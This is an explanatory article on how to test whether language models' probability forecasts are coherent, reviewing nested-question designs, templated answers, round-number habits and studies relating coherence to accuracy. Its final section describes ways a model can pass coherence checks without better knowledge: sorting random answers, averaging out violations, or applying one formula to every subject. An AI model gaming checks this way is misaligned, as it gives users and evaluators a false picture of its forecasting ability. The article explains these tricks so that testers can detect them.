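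A model's habit of repeating the same number can hide other faults. Matta and colleagues found that one model's written confidence scores, which were near-certain, broke the order rule in only 4.9% of cases. When they instead measured the same model's confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, they found violations in 31% of cases.

A model's favourite answer need not be extreme. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, gave six small open models Metaculus questions before and after a relevant news story, 1,613 pairs in all. The models' probabilities shifted much less than the human crowd's, and the models often gave "conservative or generic values". This may be partly due to the answer format, a scale from 1 to 10, which records a shift of five percentage points as either zero or ten. The largest model had 8 billion parameters,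 so the result may not hold for current systems.

Random answers are easier to rule out. Five different numbers can appear in 120 orders, and only one rises throughout, so random answers to five variants will be in the right order once in 120 times. That rate assumes the five numbers are distinct. If a model picks at random among 30%, 35% and 40%, 21 of the 243 possible sequences never decrease, so about one nested set in twelve would pass by chance, or about four in fifty.

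Copying is a bigger problem because it can produce answers that look informative. A model that copied the last two digits of the year would answer 30% for 2030, 40% for 2040 and 50% for 2050, which is the right order. If it copied vote shares of 60%, 70% and 80% in "at least" questions, every pair of answers would be in the wrong order, but in "below" questions the order would be right again. A tester can catch copying by including both "at least" and "below" questions, and by asking about both "on or before December 31, 2029" and "before January 1, 2030", which describe the same event with different digits.

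Answers computed from a formula are harder to detect, partly because developers recommend formulas. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting agents, includes instructions to turn *k* events in *n* years into a probability of 1 − exp(−*kt*/*n*) for the *t* years remaining. For the five great earthquakes in 126 years, that gives 33% over the next decade. The instructions describe the result as only one more piece of evidence, as good as its assumptions. An agent that uses only the formula will have a hazard ratio of exactly 2 on every such question, which is about right for earthquakes but not necessarily for coups or elections.

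A model's explanation can be an unreliable guide to where its number came from. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) told a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer as a heroin patient and offered it $47 today or a larger sum in 160 days. It took the $47 when the later sum was $924 and waited when it was $925. Its written reasoning was nearly the same in both cases and supported taking the money today.

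### The same deadlines for different subjects

A more reliable method is to ask about several subjects using the same deadlines and more than one wording. For example, Iran has a large nuclear programme and Iceland has none, so anyone with an informed view should give very different probabilities that each will have a nuclear weapon. A crewed landing on Mars is a useful third subject because its chance of happening in a given year should start low and then grow.

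The answers below are invented. Each is the average of a model's answers to two wordings. Those two answers differ by four percentage points, except that Models B and C give the same answer to both wordings for Iceland.

| Model and event | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | Hazard ratio, 5 to 10 years | Hazard ratio, 10 to 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Iran | 20% | 35% | 55% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
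| A: Iceland | 18% | 35% | 52% | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| A: Mars | 22% | 35% | 58% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| B: Iran | 20% | 28% | 35% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| B: Iceland | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B: Mars | 3% | 20% | 55% | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| C: Iran | 20% | 36% | 59% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C: Iceland | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C: Mars | 3% | 6% | 11% | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The tester then splits the variation in each model's 18 answers between its possible sources. Model A's averages by subject are 37%, 35% and 38%, all close to its overall average of 37%. Its averages by deadline are 20%, 35% and 55%. For each source, the tester squares each average's distance from the overall average, multiplies it by the number of answers in that average, and adds the results. This gives 33 for subjects and 3,700 for deadlines, out of a total of 3,824. The rest comes from differences between wordings and from the interaction, meaning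 the extent to which a longer deadline matters more for some subjects than for others.

| Share of the variation | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 1% | 48% | 75% |
| Deadline | 97% | 26% | 11% |
| Interaction of the two | under 1% | 25% | 13% |
| Wording | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Model A's answers are templated. They depend on the deadline and hardly at all on the subject, so the model gives Iceland a 52% chance of having a nuclear weapon within twenty years. A tester who had asked only about Iran would probably have been impressed by the smooth rise, with ratios close to 2.

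Model C distinguishes between subjects, so its five-year answers may well be informative. Its later answers add nothing, since anyone could calculate them from the five-year ones. The 13% interaction is misleading because it arises from a constant risk, which adds 39 points to an answer of 20% but only 8 points to an answer of 3%. The hazard ratios, which are all about 2, reveal the formula. A tester with many subjects can remove the false interaction by doing the split on ln(−ln(1 − *p*)). Under a constant risk this equals ln λ + ln *t*, a term for the subject plus a term for the deadline, with no interaction term.

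Only Model B's later answers depend on what the question is about. The risk it gives falls over time for Iran, grows for Mars and stays tiny for Iceland. One would expect these patterns from a belief about each subject, though the belief could still be wrong.

A real test needs more than three subjects, and at least one should have a known date when the probability has to change. For example, the probability that a Democrat wins a US presidential election held after today should be close to zero for any deadline before November 2028, jump to about a half then, and stay there until November 2032. A model that follows a smooth formula, or that habitually raises its probability at ten years, will miss that jump.

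The exact ratios deserve less weight than the differences between subjects. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated probabilities with their choices in decision tasks. Even weaker models chose as if they held degrees of belief, but the stated probabilities were a useful guide only to the direction of those beliefs. If that is also true of forecasts, a model may really believe that Mars will take longer than Iran but state ratios that are somewhat off.

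### Mutual information

One could try to replace all this with a single number. Mutual information measures how much an answer reveals about which variant the model was asked. With *V* for the variant and *A* for the answer, it is

I(*V*; *A*) = Σ P(*v*, *a*) log₂ [P(*v*, *a*) / (P(*v*) P(*a*))],

where the sum runs over every combination of variant and answer. The unit is the bit. Flat answers reveal nothing and score 0. If every variant gets its own answer, the score is the logarithm of the number of variants, which is 1.58 bits for three deadlines and 2.32 for five.

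We can apply the measure to the invented answers by sorting them into three bands: below 25%, from 25% to 45%, and above 45%. Model A's answers for five, ten and twenty years always fall in the first, second and third band respectively, so the band always identifies the deadline and the model scores the full 1.58 bits. Models B and C score only 0.39 and 0.37 bits. The crudest template scores far higher than the others, and the measure can't distinguish the belief from the formula.

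On the Iran questions alone, Model C's formula scores higher than Model B's belief. Model C's 20%, 36% and 59% fall in three different bands and score 1.58 bits, while Model B's 28% and 35% share a band, so it scores 0.92 bits. A formula scores highly because it always gives different deadlines different probabilities, even when the subject gives little reason to. The measure also ignores order, so 59%, 20% and 36% would score the same as 20%, 36% and 59%.

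Mutual information also has a practical weakness. If a model answers to three decimal places and the tester asks each question once, almost every answer is unique, so even random numbers appear to identify the variant perfectly. The tester therefore has to sort answers into bands and repeat the questions. Mutual information is useful mostly for detecting answers that don't depend on the deadline at all. With the deadline held fixed, it can also detect answers that don't depend on the subject, and Model A would do badly on that version.

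### A step at ten years

The best-known candidate for a jump at a round horizon comes from a study of preferences rather than probabilities. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most of the prompts stated a time horizon. With a horizon of one to five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time.

Claude Opus 4.7 never chose the later payment at horizons up to five years and always chose it at ten. GPT-5.4 did nearly the same. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the Claude models follow a simple rule, "under 10 years = short-term", instead of working out which payment can arrive in time.

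The experiment can't establish that, because the larger sum always arrived at exactly ten years, and a chooser who worked out what could arrive in time would switch at the same point. It also tested no horizons between five and ten years, so the switch could have come anywhere in that gap. The other evidence is that some smaller Claude models chose according to the order of the options at horizons of 20 and 50 years. But both payments arrive in time at those horizons, so the choice doesn't test whether a model can work out which ones do.

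Moving the payment to seven years would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that reasons about delivery would switch at seven, while one with a fixed rule would still switch at ten. A similar test for probabilities would ask about deadlines of nine, ten and eleven years, on subjects where nothing special happens in the tenth year, and then repeat the questions with the deadlines given in months.

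The study also shows how an average can mislead. With horizons of one to five years, the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the payment that couldn't arrive in time in 47% to 53% of cases. This near-even split came mostly from the model picking whichever option was listed first, not from indecision, since swapping the order reversed its choice in at least 94% of cases. A steady 50% in a nested-question test could likewise be the average of 90% under one wording and 10% under another. The crossed design therefore measures variation between wordings separately instead of averaging it away.

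### Round numbers

The evidence that models prefer round numbers is much stronger. Dai and Wang had six models rate their confidence in answers to test questions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, between 89% and 97% of the ratings were multiples of five. If models used all 101 values equally, the share would be 21%.

Models still favor multiples of five when the scale changes. A model with a definite level of confidence should be able to convert it, so that 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 becomes about 66 on a scale from 0 to 73. Yet between 71% and 83% of the ratings on the 0 to 73 scale were multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share was at least 58%, and one model, Qwen3-30B, gave ratings well outside the permitted range 21% of the time. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 defined as no confidence at all, the models' ratings clustered near the top.

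For two of the models, Dai and Wang also looked at the probabilities of the possible next words when the model writes its rating. Multiples of five received 92% and 94% of the probability on the 0-to-100 scale, and 67% and 70% on a 0-to-20 scale. They suspect that models tend to give the numbers that appear most often in their training text. The results are consistent with this, but Dai and Wang didn't measure how often the numbers appear.

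Telling a model to avoid round numbers probably wouldn't help much in distinguishing informative answers from templated ones. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes such an instruction among the prompts it tested on forecasting questions. A model could comply by changing every 35% to 37%, and its answers would depend on the question no more than before.

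### Whether rounding makes a report uninformative

People round heavily too. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analyzed 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, of which 74% were multiples of five. The forecasts still carried information that further rounding removed. Sorting them into three equal bands and replacing each forecast with the middle of its band made the average Brier score 12% worse, and using two bands made it 31% worse.

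The losses were greatest for the superforecasters. With seven bands, their Brier scores got worse by 40% on average, though a few questions account for much of that and the median loss was 10%. For the average superforecaster, using fewer than about 11 distinct levels of probability measurably reduced accuracy. These forecasts came an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so they don't show how much precision a forecast for 2050 can support.

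Language models' ratings also keep some information despite the rounding. Dai and Wang report how often each of six models rated a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. The results ranged from 74% to 88%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Rounding does, however, limit how much information an answer can carry. Entropy measures how varied a set of answers is, in bits, and the mutual information between question and answer can't exceed it. A forecaster who used all 21 multiples of five equally often would have an entropy of 4.4 bits, more than the 2.32 needed to tell five deadlines apart. The six models' confidence ratings had entropies between 0.95 and 1.88 bits, too low to separate five deadlines, because so many of the ratings fell on two or three numbers. Forecasts may well be more varied than these ratings, since a model answering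 test questions often has good reason to be confident. A tester can check this by calculating the entropy of the model's own forecasts.

A model that says 95 to nearly everything is therefore a problem mainly because it uses so few numbers, and much less because they are multiples of five. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, draw a similar distinction for words. They gave 19 models a number, asked for a phrase such as "very likely" to describe it, and then asked in a new query what number the phrase meant. A model with only a few phrases will miss the original number even if it uses them consistently, so the researchers compared each model's errors with those that a small vocabulary would produce anyway. Most models were consistent in both directions, but a few did no better than chance.

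In a nested-question test, averaging over subjects helps distinguish a model that rounds its answers from one that ignores the deadline. Suppose a model's underlying estimate rises by three points between two deadlines and it rounds to the nearest five. If its estimates for different subjects are spread evenly, the rounded answer will stay the same on 40% of subjects and rise by five points on the other 60%, for an average rise of three points. A model that ignores the deadline will show an average rise of zero. This works only if the model rounds to the nearest multiple. If it mostly uses a few favourite numbers instead, a small rise in its estimate can leave the answer unchanged on almost every subject, and the tester needs deadlines far enough apart to move the answer from one of those numbers to the next.

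## What language models have scored, and whether it goes with accuracy

Scores published since 2023 suggest that language models now keep nested answers in order much more often than they used to, but the tests have also changed, so no single series of scores measures the improvement. In several studies, models with more coherent answers mostly made more accurate forecasts, though the check on nested events was one of the weaker signs of accuracy.

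### Scores from 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues put their 50 questions about quantities such as the men's 100-metre record to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. GPT-3.5-turbo's forecasts strongly violated the order on 42% of the questions and GPT-4's on 16%. A strong violation means that the answers for the five dates were more disordered than if the first and third had been swapped. The models reasoned step by step, and the researchers scored the median of several runs, so a single bad run could not have caused a strong violation.

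These were forecasts of quantities, so they don't show how well either model would have ordered probabilities. The study's other checks used probabilities. The answers for an event and its negation should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points in 53% of pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo and 11% for GPT-4. GPT-4's advantage was much smaller on Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). It failed on 59% of question groups, compared with 69% for GPT-3.5-turbo. This check was stricter because the researchers took the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of just over four percentage points was enough to fail.

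Metaculus's comparison from the third quarter of 2024 did concern probabilities, and the best bots were clearly less coherent than the professionals. Bots have since caught up with professionals in accuracy. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports that ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026, which is a statistical tie. The lead had been 20 points in spring 2025. These scores don't directly measure coherence, and the probabilities bots give to the parts of a question may still add up to more than the probability they give to the whole.

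Paleka and colleagues tested o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first models to reason at length before answering. It failed the check on nested events for 27% of pairs based on questions from forecasting platforms and 18% of pairs based on news articles. The study counted only large reversals as failures. GPT-4o-mini, a small model answering without any written reasoning, failed only 10% of the news pairs. Reasoning therefore didn't guarantee more consistently ordered probabilities, perhaps because a model that reasons through each question separately can weigh the arguments differently each time.

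### Scores from 2026

*OptimismBench* (July 2026) includes a check on conjunctions, in which "A and B" is the narrower event and A is the broader one. In English, Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 erred in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. The check used only ten sets of questions, which is too few to rank the models but enough to show that such errors are no longer common.

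The same five models did much worse when the evidence in a scenario grew stronger in four steps. In English, their probabilities moved the wrong way about three times in ten. For the three models that also answered in nine other languages, the rate ranged from 26% to 47%, with the highest from Gemini Flash 3 in Japanese. *OptimismBench* interprets this as a sign that training has fixed problems with simple coherence but not with consistent updating over several steps.

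These reversals are weaker evidence of incoherence than the conjunction errors. The steps describe different situations rather than nested events, so the laws of probability don't determine the order of the answers. Someone had to judge that each step strengthened the evidence, and by how much. In another experiment from the same study, one favourable sentence raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 13 to 15 points, and one unfavourable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. Sonnet's estimates moved in the wrong direction on a third of the steps in the first experiment, but it does respond to clear evidence. Many of the reversals may come from steps too small to stand out from the random variation in its answers.

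The study's main result comes from giving 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asking separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100%, but the average totals ranged from 92.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 116.6% for GLM-4.7-flash, with GPT-5.4 at 110%. When a scenario stated the probability outright, the totals came to 100%, so the models could subtract a probability from 100% and contradicted themselves only when they had to estimate the probability themselves.

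Matta and colleagues, also in July, reported the highest failure rate for an order check in 2026. They used factual questions that take two steps to answer, such as "Where was the director of this film born?" They paired each question with a version that gave the model the correct answer to the first step and asked only the second. The second version is easier, so the model's confidence should be at least as high. The confidence of the reasoning model Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, measured by agreement among 16 samples, was lower on the easier question in 31% of cases. For five other models the rate ranged from 14% to 40%, with standard errors of seven to nine points.

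The 31% probably overstates how often the model contradicted itself. A share of 16 samples has a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points, so two questions on which the model is equally confident will often come out in the wrong order. The test also counts some mistakes as contradictions even when the model's beliefs are consistent. For example, a model that is wrongly sure Steven Spielberg directed the film will name his birthplace in all 16 samples. When the question names the real director, someone obscure, the model has to guess and its answers vary. Deadline questions don't have this problem, because anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040, whatever the forecaster believes about the subject.

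### Do the best models still fail simple checks?

FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, reports in *The best forecasters agree with themselves* (2026) that agents built on frontier models "rarely fail" logical checks outright. But in the same year, Filbry and colleagues found that models questioned in separate chats broke the rules in more than half of their scenarios, and Yuan, Alur and colleagues described order violations as common in forecasting systems.

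Some of this disagreement comes from what each side counts as a failure. Filbry and colleagues counted even the smallest deviation, while FutureSearch gives neither a failure rate nor a pass mark. The systems also differ. Filbry and colleagues tested chat models, whereas FutureSearch's agents spend several minutes on each forecast, read dozens of pages and cost about a dollar a question.

The type of check matters at least as much. Checking that nested events are in the right order tolerates small errors that checking whether probabilities add up to 100% does not. Random scatter of three points hardly ever reverses two nested events that should be ten points apart, but it makes the probabilities of an event and its negation miss a total of 100% by more than one point about four times in five. Claude Opus 4.6 fits this pattern. It made no conjunction errors in English, but its probabilities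 for success and failure added up to 95% on average. o1-mini also fits, failing 18% of the nested pairs from news articles and 52% of the pairs of an event and its negation.

FutureSearch is therefore probably right about large order violations by well-resourced agents. The evidence doesn't support extending the claim to sums, where recent models still miss by five or ten points on average. The leading models of December 2026 are newer than any in these studies and may do better. A tester will probably find few reversals in them and will learn more from interval questions.

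### Accuracy, check by check

Andrews and Sarkar measured their rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy on stock returns, where knowledge helps little. Paleka and colleagues looked for the same link on ordinary forecasting questions, using 242 from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All of the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended.

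The researchers built 15 forecasters from versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview. Most models appeared twice, once answering directly and once after written reasoning. None could search the web. For each of ten checks, the forecasters answered 200 groups of related questions from the platforms and 300 from the news. The exception was o1-preview, which was expensive and answered 50 groups per check. The researchers left out any forecaster whose Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Keeping the worst forecasters, which also tend to be incoherent, would have made the link between coherence and accuracy look stronger.

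The table shows how strongly incoherence on each check was associated with a worse Brier score. The first number in each cell uses the logarithmic betting profit and the second uses the frequentist score.

| Check | What must hold | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 / 0.67 | −0.36 / −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same answer | 0.57 / 0.61 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
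| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.21 / 0.30 |
| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.02 / 0.06 |
| And | P(A and B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.54 / 0.71 |
| Or | P(A or B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.14 / 0.24 | −0.24 / −0.31 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.77 |
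| Cond | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.69 |
| CondCond | The same rule for three events | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.69 |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 0.20 / 0.77 | −0.11 / 0.06 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 / 0.85 | 0.49 / 0.66 |

"Consequence", the check on nested events, correlates moderately with accuracy on the platform questions and weakly on the news questions. With at most 14 forecasters, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.8, and a correlation of 0.21 with one from about −0.4 to 0.7. These ranges are too narrow because they treat the forecasters as independent, although several share a model.

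One likely reason for the weak result is that a forecaster can pass an order check by giving every question the same probability. A forecaster that always answered 50% would pass Consequence and six other checks. It would fail the But check, because 50% plus 50% is not 50%, and it would fail Cond and CondCond, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. On the news questions, those three checks have the highest correlations by the profit measure. This pattern is only suggestive, since it comes from one small group of forecasters and is less clear in the other columns. Still, it makes sense that a check is more closely related to accuracy when a forecaster can't pass it by repeating one answer.

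The But check is also the most similar to the interval question. If A is "before 2030" and B is "before 2040", the probabilities of "before 2030" and "from 2030 to 2039" must add up to the probability of "before 2040". Its correlations were higher than those of the nested-event check in three of the four comparisons, which is some support for including interval questions in every nested set.

The correlation of 0.92 for Cond is probably a little too high by chance, because it is the largest of forty uncertain correlations for individual checks. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same check had a correlation of 0.71 on separate questions.

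### Nine agents and a reviewing model

FutureSearch looked for a subtler kind of inconsistency. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These answers would pass a nested-question test, because the narrower event has the lower probability. But together they imply an absurd 87.5% chance that Austria will be among Russia's targets if it invades any such country.

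In FutureSearch's method, a language model acts as a reviewer, looking for conflicts like this one among an agent's forecasts on related questions and changing the numbers to remove them. Inconsistency is measured by how far the reviewer moves the forecasts, in percentage points per question. For instance, changing 8% to 9% and 7% to 1% would move the two forecasts a total of seven points, or 3.5 per question. The reviewer works through the questions in date order, so it never uses a later forecast to correct an earlier one.

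The study covered nine agents and 1,430 yes-or-no questions from May and June 2026. The questions had already resolved, and the agents researched them in a copy of the web frozen before the outcomes. The reviewer moved the forecasts of the most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, by 0.96 points per question. It moved those of the least consistent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, by 2.04 points. These were also the most and least accurate agents, and across all nine the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

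The agents at the two ends account for much of that figure. Without them, the rank correlation among the other seven is about 0.68, which could be due to chance with so few agents. Several of the seven also share a base model. The next four agents after Opus 5 had Brier scores within 0.004 of each other, so their order by accuracy is not reliable enough to compare with their order by consistency.

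Outcomes could also have leaked into the training data of Opus 5, which runs to May 2026, closer to the questions than any other agent's. An agent trained on the outcomes would be both more accurate and more consistent, so a leak could create the correlation that the study reports. FutureSearch ran several tests for leakage and found none, but it treats this agent's position as more provisional than the others.

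A more basic difficulty is that the reviewer's corrections depend on its own forecasts. Logic alone doesn't determine how to repair the Russian forecasts, since raising the first number to 40% and leaving Austria at 7% would also remove the absurdity. The reviewer instead lowers the Austrian figure, based on its own sensible forecast that Russia is unlikely to invade Austria. If the reviewer forecasts well and moves every answer towards its own, it will move the worst agents' answers furthest. The number of points moved will then correlate with accuracy even if the reviewer ignores the relations between questions.

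FutureSearch also found that the repairs improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031. Four of the improvements were statistically significant, and agents whose forecasts needed more repair generally gained more. The repairs were therefore useful, but mixing in a second opinion from a good forecaster would produce the same pattern. The method was also more precise than the Brier score, separating 26 of the 36 pairs of agents compared with 22, but a precise measure of agreement with the reviewer would separate the agents too.

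As a control, the same model could review each forecast without seeing the related questions. If it moved the answers just as far and ranked the agents in the same order, the method would be measuring agreement with the reviewer. If it changed the answers much less, the relations between questions would matter. Repeating the study with reviewers from different developers would show whether a reviewer favours agents built on a model like itself.

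### Whether general ability explains both

Better models may be better at everything, including coherence and forecasting, and Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their result. For comparison, they correlated the forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The correlation was 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The check on nested events correlated slightly less with Brier scores on both sets, so the exam was at least as good a guide to these models' forecasting.

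MMLU's correlations with accuracy, 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, also limit how much of the link between coherence and accuracy it can explain. If ability as measured by MMLU were the only link, the correlation between coherence and accuracy would equal the correlation between coherence and MMLU times the correlation between MMLU and accuracy. The correlation between coherence and MMLU can't exceed 1, so the product can't exceed 0.55 on the platform questions or 0.38 on the news questions. The nested-event check's correlations with accuracy are below these limits, so ability could account for all of them. The Cond check's correlations, 0.92 and 0.71, are well above the limits. However, MMLU is a rough measure, and the researchers had to match some forecasters with the nearest available exam score. A measure closer to forecasting skill might explain more.

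The comparison is cleaner in chess, because the same program gets stronger when it searches longer. Fluri and colleagues checked whether the engine Leela Chess Zero gave the same evaluation to positions that must have equal value, such as a board and its mirror image. When the engine examined 3,200 positions instead of 400, large inconsistencies became 3 to 6.6 times rarer. Greater strength improved consistency in this case, but the researchers also note that engines of different designs vary in consistency in ways that don't necessarily match their playing strength.

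Results for language models are similarly mixed. In *OptimismBench*, GPT-5.4's probabilities for success and failure added up to closer to 100% than those of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and Gemini Pro 3.1 did slightly better than Gemini Flash 3. But Mistral Large did worse than Mistral Small, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's total was further from 100% than that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Coherence also has a direct link to accuracy, regardless of ability. If a forecaster gives the narrower of two events the higher probability, *p* against *q*, then replacing both answers with their average reduces the combined squared error whatever happens. The reduction is (*p* − *q*)²/2 if both events happen or neither does, and larger if only the broader one happens. For the Iran answers of 35% and 30%, the guaranteed gain is just 0.0006 per question. Even for a reversal of 20 points, it is only 0.01. Order violations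 alone therefore add too little error to explain large differences in accuracy between models. If they predict those differences, it must be mostly because they reflect other problems, such as poor knowledge or careless estimates. This fits Paleka and colleagues' finding that making a forecaster more coherent on chosen checks did not reliably make it more accurate.

A tester can control for general ability by comparing subjects within a single model. The tester scores the model's coherence on each of several hundred subjects, waits for the questions to resolve, and checks whether the model forecast worst where it contradicted itself most. Subjects also differ in difficulty, so the tester would need to compare questions on which other forecasters did about equally well. A clear link would help a model's users decide which of its answers to doubt.

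### When more capable models forecast worse

The general-ability explanation assumes that more capable models are more accurate. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found an exception for quantities that grow ever faster until something stops them, such as infections in an epidemic. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by a combined index of scores on many standard benchmarks.

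Each model described its forecast by five numbers, for example a value that it thought the quantity had a 90% chance of staying below. The researchers scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If *F*(*z*) is the stated probability that the quantity will be at most *z*, and *y* is the outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*y* ≤ *z*])² d*z*,

where 1[*y* ≤ *z*] is 1 if the outcome was at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is the squared error on a single yes-or-no question with threshold *z*. The CRPS therefore adds up the Brier scores of a nested set with a variant at every possible threshold.

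One test used a strategy game about rival civilisations. Models read a report on the state of a game and forecast figures such as a civilisation's treasury or population several turns later. More capable models tended to have better CRPS results at the shortest horizon, where the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.67, but worse results at the longest, where it was −0.42. They tended to do better on yes-or-no questions about the same games, where the correlation was 0.45.

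Merrill and colleagues traced the problem to the models' highest estimates. More capable models detected the growth and extrapolated it further, which raised their highest estimates, while their lowest hardly changed. When the growth stopped, the highest estimates were far too high. In simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention ended them, the correlation was −0.62. When cases grew linearly and then collapsed, it was +0.61, so sudden collapses alone don't cause the effect.

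An invented example shows why a single threshold can miss this. Two models forecast the number of cases in an epidemic, which turns out to be 500.

| | Cautious model | Model that extends the trend |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 cases | 50% | 45% |
| At least 10,000 cases | 5% | 30% |
| At least 100,000 cases | 1% | 15% |
| Brier score on the first question | 0.250 | 0.203 |
| Average Brier score on all three | 0.084 | 0.105 |

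The second model scores better on the first question but worse over the whole set. The CRPS would penalise it much more heavily because the range between 10,000 and 100,000 cases is so wide. Both models' answers are in order and change clearly with the threshold, so both would pass a nested-question test. The difference shows only when the answers are scored against outcomes, and only if the questions include high thresholds.

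The effect also appears in real data. At long horizons, the correlation between capability and forecasting performance was −0.54 for COVID-19 cases, −0.67 for American house prices before the 2008 crash and −0.59 for prices during hyperinflation. The researchers chose those cases knowing that the trend had broken, so the results can't show how often models fail in this way. They did not select the measles data this way, which covered 1,339 seasonal outbreaks in American states and territories between 1928 and 1962. More capable models forecast measles better two weeks ahead, with a correlation of 0.64, but worse twenty weeks ahead, with a correlation of −0.41.

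Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain these failures. Telling the models which country's COVID-19 cases they were looking at reversed the effect, so that more capable models did better. Similar information made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions. When forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

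Forecasts that extend a growth trend each follow from the data so far and agree with each other, but all of them are too high once the growth stops. FutureSearch considers this kind of error hard to make. It argues for relying on consistency because individually sensible forecasts can be consistent but wrong only if they all err in a coordinated direction.

It also weakens the case for applying results from short horizons to long ones. FutureSearch's questions resolve within weeks or months, and those of Paleka and colleagues resolved within one summer, yet both suggest that coherence could help rank forecasters on questions many years away. In the measles data, the link between capability and accuracy changed sign in less than five months. The link between coherence and accuracy may be more stable, but a correlation measured over one summer may not hold for a forecast about 2050.

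## How a model can pass without knowing more

Paleka and colleagues found that more coherent forecasters were mostly more accurate, but nobody had built those forecasters to pass coherence checks. Once a developer tries to improve a model's results on these checks, its scores can rise while its knowledge stays the same. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat, since most of the methods below are ordinary ways to improve a forecasting product.

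### Averaging or sorting the answers

The easiest method is to correct the model's answers afterwards. A short program can average any neighbouring answers that are out of order. For the Iran answers of 35%, 30% and 30%, it first replaces the 35% and the first 30% with 32.5% each. Both are still above the final 30%, so it averages all three answers and returns 31.7% for each. This procedure, called isotonic regression, finds the sequence that never falls and has the smallest total squared change from the original answers.

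The new answers contain no order violations and allow no arbitrage profit, although the program never read the question. They are also very slightly more accurate as a group, because averaging answers that are in reverse order always makes them more accurate as a group.

Correcting inconsistent probabilities can still make a single answer worse. Yuan and colleagues, in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, imagine a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Averaging the two makes both 45%. If the right probabilities were 50% and 40%, both answers improve. If they were 40% and 30%, the first answer was already right and averaging makes it wrong.

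Sorting a model's answers doesn't leave the flat answers that a tester can notice after averaging. Suppose a model answers at random and gives 62%, 15% and 48% for three deadlines. Sorted, these become 15%, 48% and 62%, which look like a considered forecast. The lowest, middle and highest of three random numbers between 0% and 100% average 25%, 50% and 75%, so over many subjects the model would seem to respond strongly to the deadline. A tester could catch this by repeating the questions and comparing countries, because on average Iran would come out no more likely than Iceland to get a nuclear weapon.

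### One guess and a formula

A model can also guess one annual probability and calculate the probabilities for longer periods from it. At 10% a year, an event has a 27% chance of happening within three years and a 65% chance within ten. The model can give the same two numbers for a coup, a volcanic eruption or a cure for a disease.

Interval questions don't expose this. The formula gives a 38% chance that the event first happens in years four to ten, and 27% plus 38% is 65%. Conditional questions don't expose it either. If the event hasn't happened after three years, the formula gives it a 52% chance over the next seven, and 52% of the remaining 73% is again 38%. All these answers come from one probability distribution, so they will pass every coherence check, and only facts about the subject can show that the distribution is bad.

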